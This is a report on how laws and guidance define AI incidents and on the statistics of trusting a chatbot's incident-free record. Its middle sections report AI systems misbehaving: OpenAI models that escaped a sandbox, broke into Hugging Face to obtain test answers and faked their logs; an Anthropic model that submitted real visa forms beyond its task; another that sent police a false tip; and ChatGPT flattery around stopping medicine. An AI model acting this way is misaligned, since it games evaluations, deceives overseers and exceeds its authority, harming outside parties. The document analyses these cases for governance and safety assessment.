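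The two duties share the definition in Article 3(49), which fits the second duty badly. The definition concerns AI systems that have led to harm, while Article 55 concerns models, which a company may still be testing. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that this kind of legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. The paper recommends reading the duty in light of its purpose of keeping regulators informed.

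### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police. The term covers these events:

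- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

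A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will, in a single incident, contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property loss. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

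These rules set very different thresholds for different events. An incident that injures one person counts if the developer lost control of the model, but one that causes $900 million in damage and no injuries does not. The law would probably not cover a chatbot that told one caller to take a fatal dose of a medicine, because nobody would have stolen the weights or lost control of the model, and one death is far short of 50.

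According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically. In New York, incident reports go to an office of the Department of Financial Services (KPMG). Illinois was the first state to require third-party safety audits (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

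### The Hugging Face event

In July 2026, an event at OpenAI tested California's definition. The company was measuring how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to an isolated test environment. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The known financial harm was limited, and there were no injuries.

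At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 (Mission Local). That is clearly right for the parts of the definition that require injury or catastrophic harm, but less clear for the part about deception.

California's AI law excludes deception only when it occurs in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena think the deception arguably falls outside the exclusion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

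In July, it was less certain that the models had deceived OpenAI, because public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. There is less room for doubt now. Mission Local reported that an investigation published in late August by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

The remaining condition is that the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with little financial harm falls far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. But if models attack an uninvolved company to improve a test score, an official could reasonably think a catastrophe has become more likely. The law doesn't define how much of an increase is "material", so the state could have defended either answer.

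People also disagreed about whether OpenAI had lost control at all. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, objects that talk of lost control confuses autonomy with a faulty reward function in a system carrying out its assigned task. An organisation can avoid this argument by defining incidents by what a system did. Reviewers can establish from logs that a system entered a computer without permission, whatever they think about why.

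### Where to set the threshold

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the event. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down, both of which SB 53 left out. After the event, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but that the work was unfinished.

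There is a reasonable case for a high threshold. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state did not intend SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. An office that receives hundreds of minor reports may overlook an important one, and companies can apply a rule about deaths more easily than a rule about worrying behaviour. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a candid account of what engineers knew and when could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. Companies that must report more events may therefore become more guarded about each one.

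Arnold and Llerena reply that SB 53 requires very little in a report: only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. The law could therefore cover many more events with little added work, and keep narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. They also object that the duty to report depends on whether a model deceived its developer or whether catastrophic risk has risen, which often becomes clear only after an investigation.

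This second argument is persuasive given the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. If an event as informative as the one at Hugging Face does not have to be reported, the threshold is too high for that purpose.

OpenAI now also wants a wider law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposes that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Conduct could meet this standard even if no one was hurt.

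In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended expanded reporting of safety incidents, independent testing, and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). CalMatters notes that they cover only catastrophic risk and leave out harms such as automated discrimination. Even the expanded rule would therefore miss most of the ways a benefits chatbot could hurt a claimant.

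### Control incidents without injury

By contrast, federal guidance counts some events that harm nobody. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or ability to oversee it. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

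Hoefer gives an example from Anthropic in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. This looks like a control incident even though it injured nobody, and it falls well outside SB 53.

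Agents can also act on an attacker's instructions, for example through prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. The guidance does not treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition also does not cover a chatbot that performs its assigned task but gets the answer wrong. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate guidance on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

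The definitions compare as follows:

| Definition | Actual or potential harm | Severity | Causal link | Who or what must suffer harm | Loss of control without injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD hazard | Potential | Any | Could plausibly lead to harm | People, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, potentially | Counts if harm is plausible |
| OECD incident | Actual | Any | Direct or indirect | Any of the same | Counts only if it causes another listed harm |
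| EU serious incident | Actual | Serious, except for breaches of rights | Direct or indirect | People, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Counts only if it causes another listed harm |
| Critical safety incident (California, New York, Illinois) | Actual, except for deception | From one injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion, depending on the event | The event must cause the harm or contribute materially to it | People or property | Counts only with deception and materially increased catastrophic risk, or with catastrophic property loss |
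| US federal control incident | Neither | Significant action | The agent acted without instruction | Nobody | Counts |

### A definition for the agency

Legal definitions determine when a company must inform a government. The agency has to decide when to stop relying on its own record, so it needs a definition that covers harm to a single claimant as well as actions the chatbot had no authority to take. It could adopt this one:

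A major incident is an event in which the deployed system's answer, action or failure to act (a) causes level 3 or 4 harm, (b) would have caused such harm if not for chance, or (c) goes beyond the system's authorised tasks and affects an outside person, organisation or computer system.

The levels might look like this:

| Level | Health | Money and benefits | Rights and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
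| 1. Minor | Brief worry | Extra calls or forms, but no loss | A rude or confusing answer |
| 2. Moderate | Discomfort that needs no treatment | A loss that the agency makes good within 14 days | Personal data shown to the wrong member of staff |
| 3. Serious | Illness or injury that needs treatment | A loss that lasts longer, or leads to debt or eviction | Unlawful discrimination, or personal data disclosed outside the agency |
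| 4. Severe | Death or permanent injury | Level 3 losses for ten or more people | Level 3 breaches affecting ten or more people |

The 14 days and the ten people are only illustrations. The agency can check its choices against its limit of one major incident per 100,000 conversations, which allows an average of 2.4 a year at its current volume. Counting only deaths as major would mean accepting more than two deaths a year, while no chatbot could meet the limit if every wrong answer counted. Managers should ask whether they could defend that many level 3 events a year in public, and they will probably want a separate and much stricter limit for level 4.

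An event should count if the harm would probably not have happened without the chatbot. If the agency required proof, it would record almost no incidents however the chatbot behaved, because it can rarely prove why a claimant fell ill. Counting every illness that followed a conversation would be just as misleading. An event should still count when a human decision came between the chatbot's error and the harm, such as when an official stops a payment because the chatbot summarised the file wrongly. While the facts are unclear, the agency can use the EU's lower standard and list the case as open once there is a reasonable likelihood of a causal link.

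A near miss averted by chance counts as major if the potential harm was at level 3 or 4, because it reveals the same fault as an incident that caused harm. The definition treats near misses averted by a safeguard differently. Suppose the chatbot states a dangerous dose and only one caller in ten acts on it and falls ill. The chatbot has made the same mistake with all ten callers, so an agency that counted only the illnesses would need about ten times as many conversations to learn as much about the fault.

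When a staff member checks every letter and corrects a dangerous one, a planned safeguard has worked. The agency should log the near miss but need not end its incident-free record. It should mention the check when it describes the record, because the record applies only while the check continues. If the agency later drops the check, it can use the log to estimate how many major incidents to expect.

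An outage counts as a major incident only if it causes harm at level 3 or 4, for example if a caller cannot get urgent advice about a medicine and ends up in hospital. The agency can track hours of lost service separately. The same outage could therefore be a major incident for a chatbot that people rely on in an emergency but not for one that gives opening hours.

The agency should depart from the federal approach to deliberate misuse. It should count harm to other people even when an attacker caused it, because a leak of medical details hurts a claimant just as much if someone tricked the chatbot into revealing them. It should not count embarrassing text that a user coaxed out of the chatbot if nobody else was harmed. The agency should label incidents that came from attacks, because attackers repeat tricks that work, and ten leaks in one afternoon may reflect a single weakness rather than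 ten independent failures.

The definition should name one person to rule on doubtful cases, and a deputy. Neither should be a manager whose project depends on a clean record. Each ruling should come within a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, with written reasons to guide later cases. Until then, the agency should describe its record as clean with one case open.

The agency has to write all of this down and date it before counting starts. If it wants to use the six months it already has, someone who has not seen the log should write the definition, and reviewers can then apply it to the saved conversations. If a level later proves to be in the wrong place, the agency can change it but should recount the earlier months and report both totals.

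By this definition, the six months described at the start of this section included no major incident. The late payment was a level 2 event, staff caught the three letters in a planned check, the outage hurt nobody, and the insults harmed no other person.

### Five events classified

The table applies each definition to five events, four real and one invented. The results depend only on what happened, not on when each law took effect or which companies it covers.

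| Event | Agency's definition | OECD | EU serious incident | SB 53 | Federal control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery, 2025 | Major if a reviewer confirms the dangerous advice | Hazard, or incident if someone came to harm | Only if serious harm followed | No | No |
| Claude's routing fault, 2025 | Not major | Hazard at most | No | No | No |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Major | Incident | Doubtful | No, according to the state | Yes |
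| False tip to police, 2026 | Major | Hazard | No, on the known facts | No | Yes |
| Benefits wrongly stopped for six weeks (invented) | Major | Incident | Arguable | No | No |

If the state is right about Hugging Face, SB 53 would not require a report of any of these five events. A supplier responsible for all of them could truthfully tell the agency that it had never had a critical safety incident. The agency should ask which definition a supplier used before giving weight to its clean record.

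Whether the flattery case counts as a major incident depends on the user's report that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine. If the agency's chatbot gave such advice, a claimant could need hospital treatment, and only luck would prevent it. A Reddit post is not enough to establish that this happened, so the named person would have to see the conversation. The routing fault made some of Claude's answers worse, without any reported harm. A misrouted request is not a major incident in itself, but a dangerous answer to it could be.

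The Hugging Face break-in meets part (c) because the models entered another company's systems without authority. The agency would not have to decide whether the models were deceptive or out of control. The EU classification is doubtful because the known harm was to property and may not have been serious.

Another Anthropic model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Hoefer reports that the company noticed only in late September and told the police in early October. The National Law Review lists unauthorised communication with outside parties among the federal examples of control incidents, so the agency would count the tip. If the police had acted on it and detained an innocent person, it would have become an incident under the OECD's definition, and possibly a serious incident under the EU's.

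In the invented case, an official relies on the chatbot's wrong summary and stops a claimant's payments for six weeks. The chatbot did the task it had been given, so the federal definition does not apply, and the loss is far too small to meet California's. Under EU law, the case would count if the mistake breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights, or if six weeks without income is serious harm to property, but lawyers could argue about either point. Under the agency's own definition, the case counts once the loss passes 14 days.

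## How much clean operation is enough

The agency's chatbot has handled 120,000 conversations in six months without a major incident, as the agency defines one. This does not establish that its incident rate is below the agency's limit of one per 100,000 conversations. A chatbot that averages exactly one major incident per 100,000 would still get through 120,000 without any about 30% of the time, and one that fails twice as often would do so 9% of the time. The agency needs to know how long a clean run has to be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Any answer assumes that staff would have noticed an incident and that the system did not change during that run.

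### The rule of three

Let p be the failure probability, so that a single conversation passes safely with probability 1 − p. If conversations are independent, n of them in a row pass safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

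The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n times p has to be about 3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the formal version of this bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

With 120,000 clean conversations, the upper limit on p is 3/120,000, or 1 in 40,000. A chatbot that failed that often would cause six major incidents a year at the agency's volume of 240,000 conversations, while the agency's own limit of 1 in 100,000 allows 2.4. To show that the chatbot meets that limit, the agency needs about 300,000 clean conversations, which takes 15 months, nine more than it has so far.

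The 95% describes the method. If the agency applied the rule to many chatbots that all failed more often than the limit, fewer than 5% of them would pass. The probability that this particular chatbot meets the limit is a different figure, because it also depends on how good the chatbot was likely to be to begin with.

| Limit on failure probability | Clean conversations needed | Time at 2,000 a month | Time at 20,000 a month | Time at 200,000 a month | Conversations needed with one incident |
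|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 months | 5 days | Half a day | 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 months | 1.5 months | 5 days | 47,400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 12.5 years | 15 months | 1.5 months | 474,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 125 years | 12.5 years | 15 months | 4,740,000 |

Accepting less confidence doesn't save much time. The agency would need 230,000 clean conversations, or 11.5 months, for 90% confidence and 461,000, or 23 months, for 99%.

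The last column of the table comes from adding the probability of exactly one failure to the equation:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.74/n

After one incident, the agency needs 474,000 conversations in total, which takes 24 months. The conversations it has already handled still count, so an incident in the tenth month only adds nine months to the original 15. A second incident would raise the total to about 630,000 conversations.

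The agency should decide in advance what it will do after an incident. Suppose it plans to stop at 300,000 if the record is clean and to continue to 474,000 if there has been one incident. A chatbot exactly at the limit then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

Good chatbots will also often fail this rule. One that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 conversations without an incident. Even one that fails a tenth as often as the limit allows would have an incident about a quarter of the time. An incident during the 15 months would therefore be weak evidence that the chatbot is unacceptable, although it would delay the proof that it is acceptable.

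### Ultra-high reliability

A stricter limit requires proportionally more clean use, and for some systems the amount needed is impossible to collect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined requirements this strict, which they call ultra-high. The best known is that a critical system in a civil aircraft should have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even a system that just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

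Someone who knew nothing else about a system would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure to have even odds that it would run for another billion without failure. One copy would take about 114,000 years to run for a billion hours.

Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, leaving the rare ones. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

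Self-driving cars brought the same arithmetic to wider attention. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

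The agency's limit of 1 in 100,000 is modest compared with these, and waiting 15 months is feasible. But if the agency set its separate limit for deaths and permanent injuries at 1 in 10 million, it would need 30 million clean conversations, which would take 125 years at its present volume.

Test conversations are quicker to collect than real ones, but they have the same limitation. Kaur calculates how much a test with no harmful answers should shift belief from one failure rate towards another half as high. Even with 100,000 independent test prompts, a perfect score halves the odds of the higher rate only if that rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. The agency's limit is just below this boundary. Small tests are enough for more common failures. For example, 299 prompts without a harmful answer give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, and AdvBench, a published set of harmful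 requests, has 520 prompts.

### The next six months instead of the long run

Managers who review a chatbot every six months mainly want to know whether it will run without an incident for the next six, and they may not need to know its long-run incident rate. Strigini recommends the same shift in focus for self-driving cars in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, arguing that people care about the number of accidents in a reasonable period of operation.

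The usual tool is Bayesian inference. It starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of p before any use, and revises them in light of the record. One simple choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean conversations, the probability that the next m will also be clean is then

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this is just over a half, so six clean months would give the agency only about a 50% chance of another six. Littlewood and Strigini found the same odds for hours of running time. For a 95% chance of staying clean, m can be only about a nineteenth of n. For the agency, that is about 6,300 conversations, or nine to ten days.

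This estimate is too pessimistic. A uniform prior implies a 99% chance, before launch, that the chatbot would cause a major incident in more than 1 in 100 conversations. Nobody would have put such a system into service. Other priors that statisticians regard as uninformative give different estimates. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on incident rates near 0 and 1, raises the chance of six more clean months to about 71%. The 21-point difference comes entirely from the choice of prior, which the agency would find hard to defend to an auditor.

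### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses a method that needs much less input. The assessor gives one number, P, the probability before the system goes into use that it is free of the relevant faults and so will never cause the incident in question. The assessor doesn't have to describe how bad the system might be if it does have faults, because the method considers every possibility and reports the lowest confidence that any of them would justify.

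To see how this works, suppose the system does have a fault, and let x be the chance that a system with this fault would get through the past period clean. Let k be the amount of future use divided by the amount of past use. The faulty system would get through both periods with probability x^(1+k), while a fault-free system would certainly get through both. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a clean future given a clean past is the chance that both are clean divided by the chance that the past is:

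confidence = [P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

The method takes the smallest value of this expression over all x between 0 and 1. If x is close to 0, the fault is so frequent that it would almost certainly have appeared already. If x is close to 1, the fault is so rare that it probably won't appear in the next period either. The dangerous faults are in between, because they are rare enough not to have appeared yet but common enough to appear soon.

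For a future period equal to the past one (k = 1), the smallest value is 2√P / (1 + √P), which is 95% when P = 0.82. So if the agency was 82% sure at the start that its chatbot had no relevant faults, six clean months justify at least 95% confidence that the next six will be clean too. The worst case is a fault that causes one incident in about 160,000 conversations and had a 47.5% chance of causing none so far.

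Bishop and colleagues call the amount of future use that a record supports at a chosen level of confidence the confidence horizon. Applied to the agency's six months, their results for constant use are:

| Further clean use | Multiple of past use (k) | P needed for 95% confidence | P needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 conversations (about 5 weeks) | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 60,000 (3 months) | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
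| 120,000 (6 months) | 1 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 240,000 (12 months) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 600,000 (30 months) | 5 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 1,200,000 (5 years) | 10 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

With P = 0.92, six clean months appear to support 95% confidence in the next 30, but the record raised the agency's confidence by only three points. For the next five weeks, by contrast, the record raises it from 50% to 95%. Bishop and colleagues point out that confidence about a future much longer than the past has to rest mostly on what the assessor believed beforehand.

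The same caution applies to a claim in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). If engineers are 95% confident that a system has no critical faults and then see it run for n hours without failure, they can expect it to run for another 10n hours. The formula gives about 96% for this case, so the engineers had nearly all of that confidence before the system began operating.

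At the other extreme, if P is zero, the lowest value for an equal period is also zero, so a clean record guarantees nothing in the worst case without some prior reason to trust the system.

The strictest targets are hard to demonstrate even with good prior evidence. Bishop and colleagues report that the 275 million miles required would fall to 69 million if the assessor was already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than the target. Strigini adds that with only 10% prior confidence, the conservative method would require more miles than the standard calculation.

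### How growth shortens the horizon

The horizon is an amount of use, so a busier service reaches it sooner. If P is 0.82, the agency's horizon is 120,000 conversations. The agency would reach it in six months at the present volume, or in three if the volume doubled.

Steady growth has a similar effect. Suppose that a service starts from nothing and its monthly volume rises by the same amount each month. Total use then grows with the square of the time. A horizon of k times past use allows the total to grow by a factor of k + 1, which takes only √(k + 1) times as long. The horizon in months is therefore

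(√(k + 1) − 1) × months of past operation

After six clean months, we can look ahead about two and a half months instead of six for a service with k = 1, and less than nine months instead of 30 for one with k = 5.

A sudden expansion shortens the horizon. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, a manufacturer adds vehicles at a constant rate for five years, then quadruples the rate. The horizon immediately falls from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes three more accident-free years to recover. An agency that wants to add a new group of claimants can do this calculation beforehand and phase the expansion so that the horizon always extends past the next review.

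### Independence and unchanged use

Both the rule of three and the conservative method assume that each conversation has the same probability of failure, independent of the others. Some methods for testing language models make the same assumption. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), for example, models each answer as an independent trial and uses the estimated failure probability to predict how many failures will occur over sustained use.

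Real conversations are not fully independent. Suppose that each claimant has four conversations about the same claim, and that the chatbot either handles all four safely or fails in all four. The agency's 120,000 conversations then amount to only 30,000 independent cases, and the upper limit on the failure probability rises from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 10,000. Faults that come in bursts, as Claude's routing errors did in 2025, cause a similar problem, because six months without an incident may have fallen between bursts.

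How much this matters is not settled. Bishop and colleagues consider independence a tolerable approximation when accidents are rare. But Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite later work from the same research centre in which small departures from independence significantly affected the results. The problem is clearer for chatbots that remember earlier conversations or carry out long jobs with tools. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves such systems out of its reliability model because each task can depend on the ones before. When in doubt, the agency can count claimants or cases instead of conversations, which is more cautious.

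The chatbot's use also has to stay the same for its past record to be a good guide to its future behaviour. Bishop and colleagues give the example of vehicles tested only in summer, whose record is a poor guide to winter. The agency's difficulty is greater, since it wants to move from routine enquiries to sensitive work. Perhaps 2% of its past conversations, or 2,400, happened to resemble that work. For those, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the incident rate of 1 in 800. The other 117,600 conversations provide little evidence about the new task.

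### Where prior confidence could come from

Every result of the conservative method depends on P, and engineers have been badly wrong about such figures. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. The first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both systems had been through expensive development and checking.

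A supplier's history is one possible basis for estimating how likely a new system is to meet the required standard. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a supplier has built n similar systems and all of them met the standard, someone who started with no opinion about the supplier's methods should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Four successes would give 0.83, about enough for 95% confidence that a clean period will be followed by another of the same length, and eleven would give 0.92. But each earlier system counts as a success only if somebody has shown that it met the standard, which would take a long record. The earlier systems must also be similar to the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

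Targeted testing can also raise P if the tests distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. Kaur considers a red-team campaign, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against the agency's chatbot, the odds that the chatbot is safe rise ninefold, which would raise a 50% probability to 90%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 90% of both kinds, its failure would provide no information. These percentages are illustrative, and an agency would have to estimate its own, for instance by running the campaign on copies of the chatbot with planted faults.

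The strongest basis for P is probably a simple safeguard outside the language model. For vehicles, Bishop and colleagues suggest a separate monitor that brakes when it detects an obstacle, because engineers can check a small device far more thoroughly than the whole driving system. The agency's equivalent might be a rule in ordinary software that no payment stops without an official's approval. Programmers can verify that the rule works as written, but P must also reflect the chance that the official approves a bad recommendation.

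### Failure probabilities above zero

The simple version of the method assumes that a system may have a failure probability of exactly zero. That is conceivable for a brake monitor but not for a chatbot that draws its words at random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports tests in which models received the same prompts repeatedly with fixed settings. Every model had a failure probability above zero, and harmful answers occurred at every temperature tested. The estimated probability was often close to zero after a few repetitions and settled at a higher level only as the number of repetitions grew. These failures involved safety rules, not benefit claims, but a chatbot for claimants produces its answers by the same process.

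Bishop and colleagues therefore outline an extension in which P is the probability that the failure probability is below some small bound q, instead of exactly zero. Salako and Muhammad later published a general solution that makes the effect easy to calculate. The worst-case confidence for the next m conversations is the simple version's figure multiplied by (1 − q)^m, the chance that a system with failure probability q would get through them without failing.

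For six more months, m is 120,000, and the choice of q makes a great difference:

| Bound q | Chance that a system at the bound stays clean for six months | P needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.82 |
| 1 in 10 million | 98.8% | 0.86 |
| 1 in 1 million | 88.7% | Impossible |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30% | Impossible |

Even if the agency were certain that its chatbot failed at most once in a million conversations, a tenth of its limit, it could not be 95% confident of six clean months. For that, it would need to know that the failure rate was no higher than about 1 in 2.3 million.

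A clean half-year is a much stricter standard than the agency's limit, which allows an average of 1.2 major incidents in that time. In the simple version of the calculation, the worst-case fault caused one incident in 160,000 conversations, a rate the agency has said it would accept. Managers have to decide which standard they want. If they can accept the limit, a forecast of no incidents is the wrong test. Salako and Muhammad show how to extend the calculation to allow up to a fixed number of future failures, which would suit the agency better.

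The agency could also shorten the period. A prior confidence of about 0.60 that the chatbot fails no more than once in a million conversations is enough for 95% confidence over one more month, or 20,000 conversations. The agency could repeat the calculation every month for as long as the record stayed clean.

However long the system ran without failure, the confidence could never rise above (1 − q)^m, because the method keeps assuming that a good system is only as good as the bound. Bishop and colleagues give the example of an assessor who starts with a bound of 1 in 1,000 and sees a billion demands without a failure. The method would still treat the system as failing once in 1,000 demands, which nobody would believe by then. The assessor has to use other evidence, such as further testing, to justify a lower bound.

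The effect of an incident depends heavily on the method. Under the rule of three, it adds nine months to the agency's wait. In the simple conservative version, it proves that the system was not fault-free, so the argument no longer holds. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when an accident ought to be alarming, but they acknowledge that their method is inadequate for systems that run long enough for some accidents to be inevitable. Salako and Muhammad's general solution can account for past failures, but the assessor must specify more detailed prior beliefs.

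### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving vehicle safety, rejects the idea of earning confidence through exposure. In the talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman argued that this approach puts road users at undue risk, whether confidence rests on accumulated miles or on a claim that the system is "probably perfect". Koopman sees the same problem in releasing vehicles in phases. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), a summary of the slides, calls "safety testing" without a driver unsafe and states that bootstrapping will not fix this.

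The objection applies to the agency. If its chatbot has a dangerous fault, the agency will learn of it when a claimant loses their income or takes the wrong dose. Each month without an incident makes the next look safer, but the claimants in the first month didn't have that reassurance, and nobody asked them whether they accepted the risk.

Bishop and colleagues set conditions that partly address this. Decision-makers must have good reason for confidence before operation begins. The system and its use must stay the same or change only in ways shown to be improvements, and past use must be representative of future use. The scale of operation must stay small enough to keep the chance of a mishap below a level chosen in advance. Strigini adds that the approach depends on extensive monitoring, and argues that companies already do something similar, but without the mathematics to calculate how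 much confidence they are entitled to.

When these conditions hold, the two sides are closer than they first appear. Koopman (2021) wants trust to rest on rigorous engineering, practicable validation and a strong safety culture, with feedback from the field to handle surprises. Much of that would also justify a high P. The disagreement is sharpest where P is little more than a guess, because the formula still produces 95% and an agency that relied on it would be risking its claimants' safety. Koopman's objection is the stronger one for today's chatbots, because their makers cannot point to anything like the checking that goes into a reactor's shutdown system.

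A later paper by the same team shows how large the early risk can be. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, suppose that a safety claim is correct with probability P, in which case the failure probability is at most a low value L. If the claim is wrong, the failure probability could be as high as H. The chance of an accident on the next use is then at most

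P × L + (1 − P) × H

Suppose a manufacturer claims, with 99% confidence, that its product fails once in a billion uses, but the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000 if the claim is wrong. The overall chance of failure per use could then be about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Similarly, if the agency is 90% confident that its chatbot meets the limit of 1 in 100,000 in sensitive work, but thinks the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000 if it doesn't, the first claimants would face a risk of up to about 1 in 9,200, eleven times the limit.

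Limiting the chatbot's worst case would lower this figure much more than improving its best case. Strigini (2025) describes "backup" arguments, which support a weaker claim that should still hold if the main one fails. If the agency restricted what the chatbot could do, so that even a badly faulty version would cause a major incident in at most 1 in 10,000 conversations, the early risk would fall to about 1 in 53,000. A backup argument helps most at the start, because after a while clean operation rules out the high failure rates by itself.

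The agency can also gather much of this evidence without putting claimants at risk, by having a member of staff read every answer before it goes out. Koopman objects in his slides to tests without a driver, and the reviewer would act roughly as a safety driver. Each dangerous draft would count as a failure in the statistics, even though it was never sent. Reviewing 300,000 conversations at three minutes each would take 1,000 hours of staff time a month for 15 months.

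## Whether an empty incident log can be believed

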